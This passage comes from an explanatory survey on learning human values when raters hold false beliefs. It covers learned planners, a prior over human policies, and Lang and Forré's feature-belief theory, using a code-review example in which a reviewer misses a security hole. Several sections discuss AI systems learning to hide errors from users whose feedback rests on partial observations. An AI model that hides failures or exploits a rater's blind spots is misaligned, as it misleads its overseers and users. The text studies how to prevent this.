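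They then showed people a robot fetching coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella keeps the robot dry but might make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot, and the other saw a mobile robot that did not look human. Each group had 12 usable participants. Before watching, the humanoid group thought a spill was more likely than the other group did (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the experimenters had made the humanoid less likely to spill. The humanoid group also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

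From seven ratings per person, the method correctly inferred both differences between the groups. The version that assumed accurate beliefs inferred the reverse, that people cared more about the other robot getting wet. This is a rare test of belief learning with real raters. But the groups were very small, both differences in the questionnaire were only modestly significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.027), and the result concerns group averages, so it doesn't show how well the method works for any one person.

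### Learning how people plan

A more ambitious approach is to learn the whole planner from data, without deciding in advance which mistakes people make. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that predicts what a person would do given a map and a set of rewards. After training the network, they inferred a person's rewards by adjusting the network's reward input until its predictions matched the person's behaviour.

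Shah et al. (2019) got around Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and adding one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner knows the person's rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 grids. In the other, it knows none of the rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal, so the network starts out imitating an optimal planner and then adapts.

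They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator. Six chose the best action according to their own plan, and the other six made the same plans but chose noisily. Some were short-sighted or tempted by nearby rewards, and some were too confident or not confident enough about where their moves would take them. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that a machine would obtain by acting optimally on the inferred rewards, with averages for the two groups calculated from the published results:

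| How the learner models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that learns with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
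| Exact planning formula that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The network with neither assumption failed almost completely, as we would expect if the data cannot separate maximizing a reward from minimizing its negative.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy loses more reward than learning the biases gains, because for an optimal demonstrator the exact formula obtained 98% of the maximum reward and the learned planners between 86% and 89%. That holds for demonstrators without noise, but the exact formula did so badly with most of the noisy ones that the learned planners were better on average. Real people are noisy, so the results seem more favourable to learning than the paper's conclusion suggests. However, few people would provide thousands of demonstrations with known goals, and networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so both the losses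 and the gains may be different today.

### A prior over the human's policies

People tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who has three routes to work and takes a slightly longer one four days in a row. If the learner already knows the person's rewards, the usual Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others.

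Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person draws a whole policy and sticks to it, with better policies more likely:

$$p(\pi)\propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

J(π) is the policy's average return. This is also a prior over policies, but it is the learner's prior about the human, whereas the policy prior in Lang and colleagues' model is the human's prior about the AI.

Suppose the cup robot's owner fetches their own cup and chooses between the hallway, worth 9, and the rug, worth 6. Each possible probability of taking the hallway is a policy, weighted by the formula with β = 0.2. The learner first assigns the rug a probability of 45%, which rises to 82% after four trips over the rug. The usual model would assign it 35% every time.

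A realistic task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to generate them from random numbers, rewarding it for policies that are both good and varied. When the learner watches a real person, it works out which random numbers would produce similar behaviour.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The method predicted real people's actions far better than the usual Boltzmann model, and about as well as a model trained on much more data to imitate people. It adapted to a person within a single episode of less than three minutes. It was also a better basis for a simulated partner than the Boltzmann model. The rewards were known throughout, so the results are about predicting behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that better predictions will lead to better reward inference, but Milli and Dragan's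 work on teaching showed that this doesn't always happen.

The same formula could describe what a user expects of an AI, although Laidlaw and Dragan do not use it that way. In the installation example with r = 1, hiding errors is worth 3 to the user and stopping is worth 1. If the user thinks the AI is more likely to follow a policy the more that policy is worth to them, then with β = 0.2 they consider hiding about 1.5 times as likely as stopping, and their suspicion after a silent log is 43%. The belief now follows from the user's values, so the learner only has to infer r.

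Even so, it may not find a unique answer, because a user with r = 5 and one with r = 12.6 would both value a silent log at −2.3. The second user minds hidden failures much more, but for that reason thinks a well-behaved AI is less likely to hide them.

### Beliefs about features

All these methods still need a fairly detailed model of what people believe. Lang and Forré try to make do with less. As mentioned earlier, they model beliefs about features instead of whole trajectories. For a person reviewing code, the features might include whether it works and whether it is safe. Lang and Forré assume that a trajectory's return is the sum of its features' strengths multiplied by how much the person values each one:

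$$G(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega),\qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega)$$

Here λ_ω(ξ) is how strongly feature ω is present in trajectory ξ, and ε_ω(o) is how strongly the person believes it is present after seeing o. R(ω) is the value they place on ω. The person rates what they believe they saw, so their rating is G_obs. The belief matrix is a special case in which the features are the steps of a trajectory.

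The numbers behind their code-review example, outlined earlier, show how this works. A reviewer rates four programs. The ratings here are illustrative, and come from a reviewer who values a security hole at −10, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 5:

| Program | Believed security holes | Believed syntax errors | Believed simplicity | Believed validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
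| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Program D has a security hole that the reviewer missed. A learner given the reviewer's beliefs can infer from D that validity is worth 5, then from A that a syntax error is worth −2 and from B that simplicity is worth 1. None of the ratings depends on the value of a security hole, so that value could be −10, 0 or 10. A learner that settled on a positive value would train an AI to write insecure code.

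A standard learner, which assumes that the reviewer noticed everything, does no better. It infers from A and C that validity is worth 5 and, since D also got 5 despite its hole, concludes that holes are harmless.

Program E is like D, except that the reviewer notices the hole and gives the program −5. The belief-aware learner compares this rating with the 5 points for validity and correctly infers that a hole is worth −10. It also correctly values D at −5, even though the reviewer gave it 5. The standard learner treats the two programs as equally flawed, averages their ratings to 0, and so values a hole at −5. If the reviewer missed ten holes for each one they noticed, the standard learner's estimate would be −0.9, while the belief-aware learner's would still be −10.

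Lang and Forré call a belief model **complete** if the ratings leave no ambiguity about the return function. They prove in Theorem 2.11 that a model is complete if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features the person believes are present in the things they rate. The true features of D are exactly the features the reviewer believes E has, so E's rating supplies D's value. The learner can therefore recover the return function even if people miss a problem most of the time, provided they sometimes recognise it and the learner knows when they did.

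Prior knowledge about values can make up for missing ratings. If the learner already knew that the reviewer dislikes a hole five times as much as a syntax error, it could infer the right value from the first four programs alone.

### Replacing the true belief model with a broader one

The learner in this example knows which features the reviewer cares about and what the reviewer believed about each program. Lang and Forré accept that this is unrealistic, so they ask when a different belief model would do instead. One model **covers** another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the other can. They show in Theorem 3.2 that if a model is complete and covers the true one, any values that fit the ratings under that model give the correct return function, so the learner doesn't have to find out what the true model is.

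For example, suppose the reviewer thinks only of "security holes", but the learner distinguishes injection flaws from memory errors. The learner's model covers the reviewer's, because it can give both kinds of flaw the same value. It is also more ambiguous. If the reviewer has only ever noticed injection flaws, the learner cannot infer the value of a memory error from the ratings. The theorem proves that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Knowing that the reviewer dislikes all holes equally would let the learner remove the extra ambiguity here.

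Lang and Forré's example uses the same kind of knowledge. A robot hand moves around a 2 × 2 grid and should press a button. A person watching from below can't tell the upper row from the lower, and doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or mirrored. A learner that treats all 16 arrangements of hand and button as different can still infer the right returns if it assumes that rotated and mirrored arrangements have equal rewards, and that only pressing can earn a reward. Without the symmetry assumption, it could reward a press in one arrangement and penalise it in the mirror image, and the mistake would never show up in the ratings.

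A learner could cover every possible person by allowing an unexplained error in each rating, but then any values would fit any ratings, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. A broad model is useful only if something else, such as varied examples or knowledge about values, removes the ambiguity it adds.

Covering also doesn't protect against a model that is wrong. If the learner wrongly assumes that the reviewer noticed the hole in D, only a value of zero fits the ratings of the first four programs, which rules out the true value of −10. Lang and Forré leave to future work a theory of models that almost cover the true one.

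### Using an AI model to stand in for the human's beliefs

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a foundation model, meaning a large AI model trained on broad data. Such a model represents its input internally as a long list of numbers, and there is evidence that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of these numbers. If everything the person cares about is such a sum, nobody has to write out the person's features. Their proposal has three steps:

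1. Give the model what the person saw, in a form that reproduces the person's understanding of it, and record its internal numbers.
2. Fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum predicts the person's ratings.
3. Give the model the full trajectory, apply the same weights, and use the result as the reward for training.

The first step is difficult because the model must share the person's blind spots. A model that detects the hole in program D would mislead the learner about why the reviewer liked it. Lang and Forré suggest prompting or fine-tuning the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can imitate a person's answers without representing the person's beliefs internally. In some research, a model's internal numbers indicated that a statement was true while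 its output contradicted the statement.

If the person's only limitation is missing information, one proposal is to use the same model in both steps and hide from it what the person could not see. Training would then be ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model would see only the person's view while learning from the ratings, and the full trajectory afterwards.

This may work when only the missing information matters, but two readers of the same silent log can still disagree about what it leaves out. The AI model's expectations about how agents behave are, in effect, a policy prior. If the model assigned a higher probability to hidden errors than the user would after seeing a silent log, this method could produce a learner that hides errors, like the earlier one that overstated the user's suspicion.

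Comparisons create a further difficulty because they determine ratings only up to a constant. This is harmless in Lang and colleagues' model, but a foundation model's internal numbers don't have a fixed total, so a constant shift in the ratings can become an uneven shift in the returns. Lang and Forré's paper reports no experiments, and they say that only experiments can establish how much this matters and whether the proposal works.
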